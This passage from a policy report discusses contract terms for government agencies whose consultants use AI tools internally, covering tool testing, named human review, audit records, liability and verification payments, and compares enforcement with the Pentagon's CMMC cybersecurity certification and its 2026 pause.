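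The firm can reuse the old test items as long as nobody has used them to adjust the tool. Most of the cost of testing is confirming the right answers. If that takes half an hour per item at $150 an hour, the first test of 300 items costs $22,500. If rerunning the tool and comparing its answers takes five minutes per item, the repeat test costs $3,750.

The DTA template requires the seller to give 90 days' notice of continuing modifications to the cloud service, and each modification must pass the same acceptance tests as the original. The seller may use only the approved underlying model, and must get written approval before making a change that would take the model outside the approved requirements. Optional terms include a warranty that updates won't reduce the system's performance and a duty to restore an earlier version on request. The EU clauses require a new conformity assessment after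 a "substantial modification", which means formally checking the system against the contract's requirements again.

A consultancy that subscribes to a chatbot can't promise 90 days' notice of a new version, because it may learn of the version on the day it appears. Some vendors let business customers stay on a fixed version for a while, which would give the firm time to retest. Otherwise, the contract could require the firm to stop relying on the tool for the listed tasks until the new version passes the retest. The firm may not notice an unannounced change, so the contract should also require retests at regular intervals, perhaps every three months.

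The order form collects only the names of AI systems and gives ChatGPT and Copilot as examples. A product can keep the same name across many versions, so the buyer should add a column for the version.

### ISO/IEC 42001 as an alternative

A buyer who doesn't want to write test terms can require compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. The DTA template has a short clause for this, which requires the seller to run a management system that follows the standard and, if the buyer asks, to show evidence within ten business days. A longer alternative requires the seller to write a risk-management system for the specific contract and submit it to the buyer for review and approval. The DTA recommends the short clause for lower-risk projects and the longer one for complex, higher-risk projects, and warns that sellers may raise their prices for either.

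Compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 can show that a firm has policies, trained staff and someone in charge. These make it more likely that the firm tests its tools, but compliance doesn't show how often a particular tool gets drainage wrong. An agency could sensibly accept compliance as evidence about the firm and still ask for the tool's test results on the task.

### Review by a named person

Deloitte told Finance that trained staff had reviewed the AI's output against source materials. The firm could have given the same answer under the new order form, which requires suppliers to check output but doesn't specify a reviewer, method or standard. Mallesons thinks a supplier probably can't guarantee that AI output is accurate, but can ensure that someone checks it so that the delivered work is right.

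A better term would name the reviewer and describe the required checks. For a report, the reviewer opens every cited source and confirms that it exists and supports the claim it is cited for. For a design, the reviewer compares each input with the site plan and official tables, then redoes the calculation. An engineer in responsible charge already has a duty to understand the design, so for sealed drawings the term mostly adds a record of the review.

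The EU clauses and the DTA template both expect the people who oversee an AI system to understand its limits and the human tendency to rely too much on its output. Kiley (2026), a partner at the law firm HWL Ebsworth, suggests in *Rethinking Contracts in the AI Era* requiring deliverables to be free of fabricated sources, regardless of how the supplier produced them. With that wording, the buyer doesn't have to prove that AI caused the error.

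A firm complies by having the reviewer sign a list of the items checked and what each was checked against. The term fails if the reviewer signs without reading, or if the person who prompted the tool also reviews its output and sees what they expect to see. The contract can require someone else to do the review and state the hours set aside for it. It should also require the agency's consent before the firm replaces the reviewer, or the expert named in the bid may hand the job to a new graduate.

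### Records and audit rights

An auditor usually can't check AI-assisted work by rerunning the same prompt because, as Kiley notes, identical inputs can produce different outputs. Ordinary audit rights rely on identifiable authors and working papers that an auditor can follow, but with AI, an auditor may need the prompts and records of which systems the supplier used. Kiley's suggested clause goes beyond a general right to inspect records and requires information about the AI itself.

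The order form requires the supplier to keep "detailed records" of the AI system, the scope of its use, the data it handled and the other systems it interacted with, and to hand them over promptly on request. Prompts and outputs probably count as data the system handled, but the form doesn't mention the reviewer's corrections, which are the best evidence that a review took place. Its AI terms also don't say how long the supplier must keep the records. Mallesons warns that the equivalent duty in the DTA's model clauses lasts only while the supplier is using AI to deliver the services.

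That retention period is too short for a drainage design, because the firm might delete its logs before an error was discovered. Under the EU clauses, the supplier keeps the logs under its control for the length of the contract and then hands them to the public body. This would also suit a design contract, since the agency is more likely than the firm to exist in its current form a decade later. The agency must be willing to store prompts that may contain personal information and to take responsibility for their security.

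The DTA template gives the buyer a broad audit right. With reasonable notice, the buyer or anyone it authorizes in writing may visit the premises, copy relevant material and inspect the seller's working practices. Each side bears its own costs, and the seller must promptly correct any errors found in the audit. An optional clause extends the right to risk assessments, trial results and documents on reliability.

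A firm can comply with audit terms by saving each AI session in the project folder, along with the model version and the marked-up draft. Audit rights do little if staff used personal accounts, because the firm may have no records to show. They also don't cover the company that runs the chatbot, which isn't a party to the contract. An agency could partly make up for this by adding a right to watch the firm run 20 of the agency's own test items through the tool.

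### Subcontractors

A supplier might hire a freelancer to write two chapters, and the freelancer might use any chatbot. The order form makes the supplier fully responsible for the result, including AI use in its supply chain, and bans certain systems there, such as DeepSeek's products. But it requires only the supplier to check output and keep records. An auditor who asked for the freelancer's prompts might get nothing, and the supplier could argue that it had no duty to collect them.

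Kiley's revised wording forbids subcontractors to use AI on the customer's data, or to use it to generate outputs, without the customer's express approval. That doesn't give the agency the subcontractors' records, so the contract should also require the supplier to pass its duties on testing, review and records down to them.

A flow-down clause that covers every company in the chain would be unworkable. Kiley describes typical AI-assisted work as a chain in which the supplier depends on a cloud provider, which hosts a model from a company such as OpenAI. Neither the cloud provider nor the model company will sign an agency's terms for one report. GSA's flow-down was written for AI that agencies buy, but its approach is better because it applies to subcontractors according to the work they do. For AI that contractors use internally, the duties could apply to anyone who writes, calculates or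 codes part of the deliverable. The supplier would remain responsible for tools it only subscribes to.

### Notice of errors

The order form's AI terms require immediate notice only when the supplier discovers that it has used a banned system. A firm that finds an invented source in a report it has already delivered has no AI-specific duty to tell the agency.

The DTA template requires a seller to notify the buyer immediately of an AI incident or hazard, and buyers can add incorrect output as a trigger. That trigger makes sense for a chatbot that answers the public. For a consultancy's drafting tool, it would require a notice whenever a draft contained a mistake, even if a reviewer corrected it minutes later. A term for internal use should cover errors in delivered work and failed tests of tools the firm has already relied on.

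The duty to report an error should also not depend on whether AI caused it. Deloitte's first accounts didn't mention AI, and a firm may not know which tool produced a sentence. If the firm must report any material error, the buyer can ask how it happened and which other deliverables used the same tool.

The DTA template also lets the buyer declare an event significant by written notice, which would have helped the Australian officials who spent weeks considering whether Deloitte's errors were a "Significant Event". The seller then has three business days to report on the event and, if asked, ten business days to propose a plan to fix it. The seller can still disagree, but it can't delay the report by arguing about the definition.

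### A remedy tied to the harm

Contracts often limit a supplier's liability to the fees it earns. Kiley argues that this works for routine problems such as delay but poorly for AI errors, because the harm can far exceed the fee and AI may lower the fee that sets the limit. In the earlier example of a design job, AI cut the firm's proposed fee from $60,000 to $39,000. A limit equal to the fee would fall by $21,000, but the agency would still pay as much to dig up and replace an undersized drain.

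In the order form, the agency can keep the panel's default limit or set a higher one for the contract. Kiley proposes exceptions or higher limits for failures specific to AI, but these could discourage suppliers from admitting that they used AI. It would be better to tie the higher limit to missing verification. If an error reaches the agency and the firm can't produce a review record for that item, the higher limit would apply, whatever tool the firm used. The firm would then have a financial reason to do the review and keep the record.

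The agency also needs someone to find the remaining errors. Under the DTA template's "cure plan", the seller has five days to explain what caused a problem and how it will prevent a repeat, and the plan isn't complete until the buyer has checked the work and confirmed it in writing. For a faulty report, the buyer could add a full recheck by someone it chooses, at the seller's expense, rather than leave it to the seller as Deloitte's clients did.

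A higher liability limit does little for the agency if the firm can't pay. Kiley warns that insurers may start to exclude AI or attach conditions to coverage, and recommends a contract term requiring professional indemnity insurance that applies to the services. A buyer should ask to see the exclusions before the work starts. Penalties for false statements don't compensate the agency for losses such as a flooded depot.

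### Paying for verification separately

An agency can remove the reward for skipping checks under a fixed price by making verification its own line in the price.

In the earlier example, a firm that skipped a $40,000 check could bid $360,000 against a careful competitor's $400,000. To remove this advantage, the agency could announce a fixed $40,000 payment for verification and compare bids only on the rest. Both firms would then bid $360,000, and the winner would receive the $40,000 only when it delivered signed review records.

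| | One total price | Fixed verification line |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firm's bid | $400,000 | $360,000 + $40,000 |
| Careless firm's bid | $360,000 | $360,000 + $40,000 |
| Careless firm's advantage on price | $40,000 | None |
| What a firm loses if it skips verification | Nothing immediately | $40,000 |

When payment depends on records of the required work, a firm that skips the work has to fake the records to get paid. Some firms would, but many that might quietly skip a review would not commit fraud.

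The agency should set the amount for verification rather than leave it to the bidders. If each firm prices its own verification, one that wants to win will enter $5,000 and promise the same work as its competitors. The agency could fix only the number of hours and the reviewer's minimum qualifications and let firms quote a rate, but a firm could then quote an implausibly low rate and recover the difference in its drafting price. Fixing the whole amount is simpler, though the agency may guess wrong and pay $40,000 for checks that a good firm could do for $25,000.

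Paying per item reduces that risk for work that is easy to count. At the rate assumed earlier, checking Deloitte's 185 footnotes would have cost about A$7,700, or roughly A$42 each. An agency could pay A$42 for each reference on a signed list that records where the reviewer found each source. A firm that checked 100 of the 185 would receive a little over half the money.

Australia's forms would allow a separate payment line for verification. The order form links milestones to payment, and the user guide recommends setting out a payment schedule under the fees. The guide also tells agencies to question charges that suppliers add on top of their fees, so the request for quotes should include the verification line. The recruitment order form allows payment terms as short as five calendar days for electronic invoices, which isn't long enough to read a 200-page report. The contract should therefore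 require the agency to accept the review records before the supplier can invoice for verification.

### What suppliers object to

A supplier could reasonably complain about spending $22,500 to test a tool for a $60,000 job. Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map EU Model Clauses for AI Procurement* warns that even the light EU version may be overkill in many cases, although those clauses concern AI that the customer buys. An agency could accept one test across several contracts, as long as the task and the model version are the same. It could also prepare a test set and lend it to every firm on a panel. A set of 300 references with known faults would serve hundreds of reports, though the agency would have to replace the references regularly and keep them private so that firms couldn't tune their tools to the answers.

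**Trade secrets.** ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts*, a guide from a contract-software company, reports that suppliers resist listing every tool and model because competitors might learn from the list. Agencies rarely need to publish that information. The Australian order form lets the parties name parts of the supplier's working papers as confidential, and the DTA template allows for a confidentiality deed before an auditor sees anything. A firm could show its prompts only to the auditor, but it should still have to give the agency its error rate, which the agency needs to decide how far to trust the work.

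According to the same guide, suppliers complain that long notice periods slow innovation. Its sample clause for buyers asks for 60 days' notice of new AI systems, and during that time a firm might have to use a worse tool on government work than on its private contracts. A better contract would allow a new version of an approved tool as soon as it passes the original test, and would require the firm to send the agency the result the same day. A firm that automated its test could switch within a day or two.

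**Small firms.** The burden on small firms is the most serious objection in Australia, where agencies can generally approach only small and medium-sized firms for advisory panel work under A$125,000. Heavy terms on small contracts would therefore fall mainly on the firms least able to meet them. These firms could instead comply by having a qualified person rework every AI-assisted calculation from the original inputs. For a job with 40 such calculations, this could take 20 hours and cost $3,000 at the rate used above. The firm wouldn't need a 300-item test, because the rework would find the tool's errors on the actual job. Reworking becomes more expensive as the job grows, so larger firms would usually prefer to test.

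### An illustrative clause

The wording below is only an illustration. A buyer would need to fit it to the contract and take legal advice.

1. The supplier may use only the AI tools listed in Schedule A, and only for the tasks listed beside them. Spelling and grammar checkers need no approval.
2. Before relying on a tool for a listed task, the supplier will test it on 300 past items that the agency has picked at random. A qualified person must already have confirmed the answers. The supplier will report every test and every error to the agency, and may rely on the tool only if it meets the limit in Schedule A.
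3. The supplier will repeat the test when it learns that the model has changed, and at least every three months.
4. The supplier may skip the test if a qualified person reworks every AI-assisted item without using the tool.
5. The reviewer named in Schedule B will open every cited source, check every calculation against its original inputs, and sign a list of what they checked.
6. The supplier will save all prompts, outputs, model versions, test results and review lists, and give the agency a copy at the end of the contract. The agency or its auditor may inspect them at any time on ten working days' notice.
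7. The supplier will put these duties into any subcontract for writing, calculating or coding part of the work.
8. If the supplier finds a material error in delivered work, it will tell the agency within five working days, whatever the cause, and list its other work for the agency that used the same tool.
9. The agency will pay the verification price in Schedule C after it accepts the signed review lists.
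10. The supplier will correct material errors at its own expense and pay for a recheck by someone the agency chooses. If it has no review record for the faulty item, the higher liability limit in Schedule D applies.

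## Checking that suppliers keep the terms

A consultancy that has promised to open every cited source can spend 31 hours doing so, or one minute signing a false list of the sources it opened. That requirement changes what the firm does only if the agency is likely to check and can then impose a penalty that outweighs what the firm saves by not doing the work. US federal contracts already give agencies several ways to do this. Almost none were written with AI in mind, and they differ considerably in what the agency has to prove. The rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation may change some of them.

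### Inspection and acceptance

The standard clause for fixed-price services lets the government inspect and test the work at any reasonable time. Someone has to notice an error before the agency can reject a deliverable for it, but the agency then has to show only that the deliverable doesn't meet the contract. It needn't prove that the firm was careless or that AI caused the error.

A small random check would help more than another read-through. The Australian employment department listed more than 20 untraceable works among about 185 footnotes in Deloitte's documents. An official who looked up 20 footnotes at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. At ten minutes a footnote, that would take three hours and 20 minutes. Sampling is much less likely to catch rare errors. If one of 70 drainage calculations is wrong, reworking ten at random has only a one-in-seven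 chance of finding it.

Accepting work limits what the agency can do about defects later. Under the standard clauses for supplies and construction, acceptance is final except in cases of fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and latent defects, which are faults that a reasonable inspection wouldn't have found. Under the usual terms for commercial services, which cover a lot of consulting, the agency must act within a reasonable time after it noticed or should have noticed the defect. An invented reference weakens the agency's position under either rule, because a search would have shown that it didn't exist.

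Agencies keep more rights against designers. Under the long-standing clause for architects and engineers, the government does not waive its claims by approving or paying for the work, and the firm must correct its errors without extra pay. But if a design error means digging up a depot's drains, the agency must prove that the firm fell below the standard of care to recover that cost.

### Doing the work again, and holding back the money

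If services don't meet the contract's terms, the agency can require the firm to perform them again at no extra charge. If that can't fix the problem, the agency can cut the price to reflect the reduced value. If the firm refuses to redo the work, the agency can hire someone else and charge the firm for it, or terminate the contract for default. To use any of these remedies, the agency has to show which work was defective.

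When a contractor uses AI, one error casts doubt on everything the same tool produced. If an agency finds a wrong runoff coefficient in one of 70 calculations, it can make the firm redo that one, but it has no proof that the other 69 are wrong. A firm that redoes the work with the same tool may also repeat the error or make a new one. The contract can deal with both problems by requiring a person to redo every item of the same type without the tool after an error is found.

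An agency can also refuse to pay for work that doesn't conform, and on fixed-price design contracts it has long been able to hold back up to 10% of each payment when it needs to protect its interests. The contractor can dispute a deduction and take it to an appeals board or court, where the agency must justify it. The agency also has little time to check the work, because the standard payment clause counts late-payment interest as if the agency had accepted the work seven days after delivery, unless the contract sets another period.

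Agencies find it harder to act on missing checks than on wrong answers. If a report looks sound but the firm can't show that anyone reviewed it, the agency has no defective report to reject. It can withhold money for the missing review only if the contract required the firm to deliver a record of it.

### Ratings and exclusion

Agencies rate their larger contractors in a government-wide database, usually once a year and at the end of the contract. Officials grade areas such as quality, schedule and cost control on a five-step scale from exceptional to unsatisfactory. Buyers can consult the ratings for three years, or six for construction and design. The agency must support each grade with a written explanation, but it doesn't have to prove a breach. The firm can comment and ask a more senior official to review the grade.

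Ratings are a poor way to record AI errors because officials will often have graded the work before anyone finds the mistake. The official filling in the form may also know nothing about the firm's tools. But an official who checks a sample of the footnotes could record that the firm cited books that don't exist, which would help the next buyer more than the grade.

Suspension and debarment bar a firm from new contracts across the federal government. A suspension is temporary and requires "adequate evidence" of misconduct. Debarment generally lasts up to three years and requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the misconduct more likely happened than not. The grounds include fraud, false statements, and willful or repeated failure to perform a contract. The government can also debar a firm if one of its principals knowingly fails to disclose credible evidence of a false claim.

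One careless report would seldom meet these tests. Debarment is also meant to protect the government from firms it can't trust now, not to punish them for the past. A large consultancy that has dismissed the responsible partner and written a new review policy can therefore argue that it is now trustworthy, and departments that depend on it have reason to agree, while a ten-person firm has a weaker case. The threat of debarment probably works best against firms that repeatedly fake review records.

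### False statements

The False Claims Act punishes firms that knowingly submit false claims for government money. The government must prove that the claim or a statement behind it was false, that the firm knew, and that the falsehood was material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. Knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but not an honest mistake or ordinary negligence. A firm that loses pays three times the government's damages, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

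An invented reference alone will rarely count as a knowing false statement, because the firm usually didn't know the source didn't exist. The government might argue recklessness if the firm's own policy warned that chatbots invent sources and nobody checked. The case is much simpler if a reviewer signed a review list without opening the sources and the firm billed for the review, because someone then knowingly made a false statement.

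If an agency pays a supplier a separate $40,000 for verification, and the supplier fakes the records and gets caught, it would owe $120,000 in damages and at least $14,000 in penalties. Faking would therefore lose money on average if the chance of discovery were above about 30%. The junior employee who had to sign the list could collect $20,000 or more for reporting the fraud, which makes discovery more likely. Justice Department lawyers may not pursue a case this small, but a law passed in 2024 lets agencies pursue claims of up to $1 million themselves.

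An agency can also weaken its own case by paying despite a known breach. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that when the government pays in full while knowing that a firm broke a requirement, the payment is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. If an agency notices missing review lists and pays every invoice anyway, the firm could cite those payments as evidence that the lists weren't material.

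### Defense contractors and their own word

Cybersecurity at defense contractors is a good test of whether firms keep terms that the government rarely checks. The Defense Department has about 200,000 suppliers, and since 2016 it has required those that hold sensitive unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). For years, it relied mostly on the contractors' own statements that they met them.

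The department's inspector general found in 2019 that companies weren't meeting the requirements consistently. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, recounts that in 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation. The ten weren't a random sample; if they had been, the result would imply with 95% confidence that at least 74% of contractors were in violation. A firm also counts as a violator if it misses just one of 110 requirements. Still, the finding casts doubt on a system in which firms vouched for themselves.

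A firm's own score can be far off. According to the Justice Department's account of a 2025 settlement, the defense contractor MORSE Corp had reported a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. Its own consultant later put the real score at −142, and the firm didn't correct its report until after it received a subpoena. MORSE paid $4.6 million. Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled a similar case for $875,000. The government didn't need a security breach to bring either claim, as the security company Hive Systems points out in its post *Update on the CMMC Pause*.

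The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors protect sensitive information. Congress called for a framework in a 2019 law, and the department simplified the first version after industry complained about cost and complexity. Firms with less sensitive data still assess themselves. Firms with sensitive defense information would need an assessment every three years by an outside assessor, who reads company records, interviews staff and tests some of the security controls. Government assessors would handle the most critical programs.

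The first phase of the Defense Department's CMMC program began on November 10, 2025, and requires only self-assessment. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's post *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), outside assessments were due to expand from November 10, 2026, government-led assessments were due to follow a year later, and the whole program was due to apply to every covered contract by November 2028.

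### The pause

On July 13, 2026, the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended the second phase four months before it was due to begin. Self-assessments continue, along with some checks by government assessors, but officials had to remove requirements for outside assessments from open solicitations. The department's main reason was the cost to small firms, and officials also cited a shortage of approved assessors, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek.

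The Pentagon estimated that a small firm would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment, with about $31,000 going to the assessor and the rest to preparation. The Small Business Administration put the full cost of compliance at up to about $594,000. By these estimates, the assessor's fee is about 5% of the total and the whole assessment about 17%. Most of the remainder pays for security that firms handling this data already had to have. CSIS makes the same point about critics who confuse the cost of assessment with the cost of security.

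Contractors' comments partly support this. The department received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). In the 997 responses covered by internal summaries, respondents often complained about software licenses, documentation and uncertainty over which information needs protecting. Some firms did name assessment fees as a burden, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which relays reporting by Federal News Network.

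Whether there are enough assessors is harder to judge. By late 2025 there were 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors. GAO warned that the department had no documented plan in case these were too few, and that relying on waivers could undermine the program. But ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* reports that assessors completed only 125 certifications in February 2026, when they had capacity for 1,496. ISI sells compliance services, so it gains from saying that firms need more preparation. Both could be right, because there were enough assessors for the firms that were ready but too few for the whole program. The department's 2024 rule expected about 77,000 firms to need outside assessment, and renewing that many certificates every three years would take more than 2,100 assessments a month.

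Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that in late October a department task force set out short- and medium-term steps, including clearer guidance for assessors and possibly a narrower restart of the second phase. The department had approved none of them. In the meantime, enforcement relies more on the False Claims Act, and Skadden's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) advises contractors to take more care over the accuracy of their scores. Enforcement under the Act is slow. By mid-2026 there had been no cybersecurity settlements that year, although people in the industry believed that more than 100 cases were waiting, according to Summit 7's *We Predicted 2026. Here’s What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* (2026).

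### How far the comparison holds for AI

Contractors have similar incentives when they report on their security and on their checks of AI output. The client cannot see the firm's network or its AI checks, and the firm can easily claim to have done the work. There is no obvious reason to expect contractors to report their AI checks more accurately than they reported their security.

An assessor would have a much harder time with AI, though:

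| | Cybersecurity | Internal AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Standard to assess against | 110 published requirements | No agreed list or test |
| What the assessor examines | The firm's network | A tool's results on one type of task |
| How long the result lasts | Three years | Until the model or the task changes |
| Whether the agency can check for itself | Seldom, because the network belongs to the firm | Often, because it receives the work |

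An assessor can see whether staff need a second password to log in, but whether an AI drainage tool is accurate enough depends on the sites where it is used. The assessor could still check whether the firm tested the tool, who confirmed its answers, and whether the signed review lists match the marked-up drafts. These checks would show whether the firm follows its own rules, but not whether those rules are good enough.

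The last row matters most. The Pentagon can't inspect thousands of private networks itself, so it needs others to do it. But an agency that receives a report or a set of calculations can check the work directly, or pay someone to, without learning anything about the firm's AI.

### Whether agencies can do the checking

Someone in the agency has to check that suppliers keep the terms, or at least know to ask for a check. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who handle AI purchases in seven US cities, from December 2023 to June 2024. They recruited through personal contacts, and large cities were overrepresented, so typical local governments may be less prepared than the ones in the study.

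Many AI purchases never went through formal bidding. Staff could buy tools below a price threshold with a government card, use free ones, or join a cooperative contract. In some cities, the people responsible for AI didn't know what their colleagues had bought. The researchers didn't count how often this happened. Three of the seven cities had changed how they buy AI, some by adding a separate review that could also cover cheap and free tools.

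Lack of knowledge was also a problem. "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI," one procurement specialist told the researchers. Another participant described buying a chatbot without discussing its accuracy with the vendor. Reviews of ordinary software usually don't cover whether it works, because buyers assume it was programmed correctly. Some staff regretted contract terms only after problems appeared.

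In these purchases, the vendors advertised that they were selling AI. A city that doesn't ask about accuracy in that case is unlikely to ask an engineering firm that has said nothing about AI. An older study of 42 agencies, which Kuehnert and colleagues cite, found that governments consistently lacked basic information, such as training data, about the algorithms they themselves used.

Even a program with complete rules can lack trained staff. When GAO reviewed the Pentagon's preparations for CMMC, the department offered its purchasing workforce three courses, all voluntary. By September 2025, seven months after the introductory course opened, 267 people had finished it and 18 had finished the course for senior officials. The course for the people who write and manage contracts started that month, two months before the requirements took effect. Officials were still deciding whether to make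 any of the training compulsory.

Checking references takes much less expertise than judging a firm's security or its AI. Suppose an agency receives 400 reports a year and looks up 20 references in each. At ten minutes per reference, that would take about 1,330 hours, which is less than one full-time job. But redoing calculations takes a licensed engineer, and many small agencies don't employ one.

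### Outside assurance for AI

Agencies could get around the shortage by having an independent body check contractors' use of AI, as CMMC's assessors were to check their networks. An assessor can build expertise that a small city never will, and one assessment can serve every agency that hires the contractor. The record of self-reporting in cybersecurity also strongly supports independent checks. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) notes that self-assessments "are not the same as independent" checks. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026), Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argues against loosening the standard.

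Suppliers can continue assurance work after the rule that prompted it is paused. After CMMC's Phase 2 pause, most respondents to a survey by Redspin, which works in the CMMC market, were still pursuing certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

The cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Spread over three years, $102,000 is $34,000 a year, or about 7% of revenue for a firm with $500,000 in annual government work and less than 0.1% for one with $50 million. A new firm has to pay before it wins a contract. Large contractors can raise subcontractors' costs further by demanding a higher level of certification than they need, as CSIS found them doing under CMMC. The public pays some of the cost through higher prices, since contractors can build compliance costs into their rates, as Federal News Network's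 *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) explained. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon help small manufacturers with the cost, and CSIS suggests federal loans.

Assessments may also be unreliable. Under CMMC the contractor picks and pays the assessor, which gives the assessor some reason to be lenient. Assessors work from 110 written requirements, but Cyber AB, the body that accredits them, still says it wants fewer "inconsistent conformity interpretations". People assessing AI safety would start without such a list, so two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same firm without either being wrong.

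A certificate could also make things worse if officials stopped checking the work. An official who must soon accept a 200-page report may well skip the footnotes if the supplier is certified. The certificate would go out of date too, as a tool's test results do. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has made a similar complaint about CMMC, the department's cybersecurity certification for contractors, saying it should depend less on assessments at a single point in time.

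For most reports and designs, an agency would do better to have an outsider check the work than certify the firm. It could pay an engineer to redo 20 calculations from the original inputs, choosing the engineer without any say from the firm. At half an hour per calculation and $150 an hour, that costs $1,500. A small supplier pays nothing unless the check finds errors that the contract makes it pay for. Certifying the firm makes more sense where the agency can't see the risk in what it receives, as when a consultancy puts personnel records into its own chatbot. Assessors already have a published list of security requirements for that.
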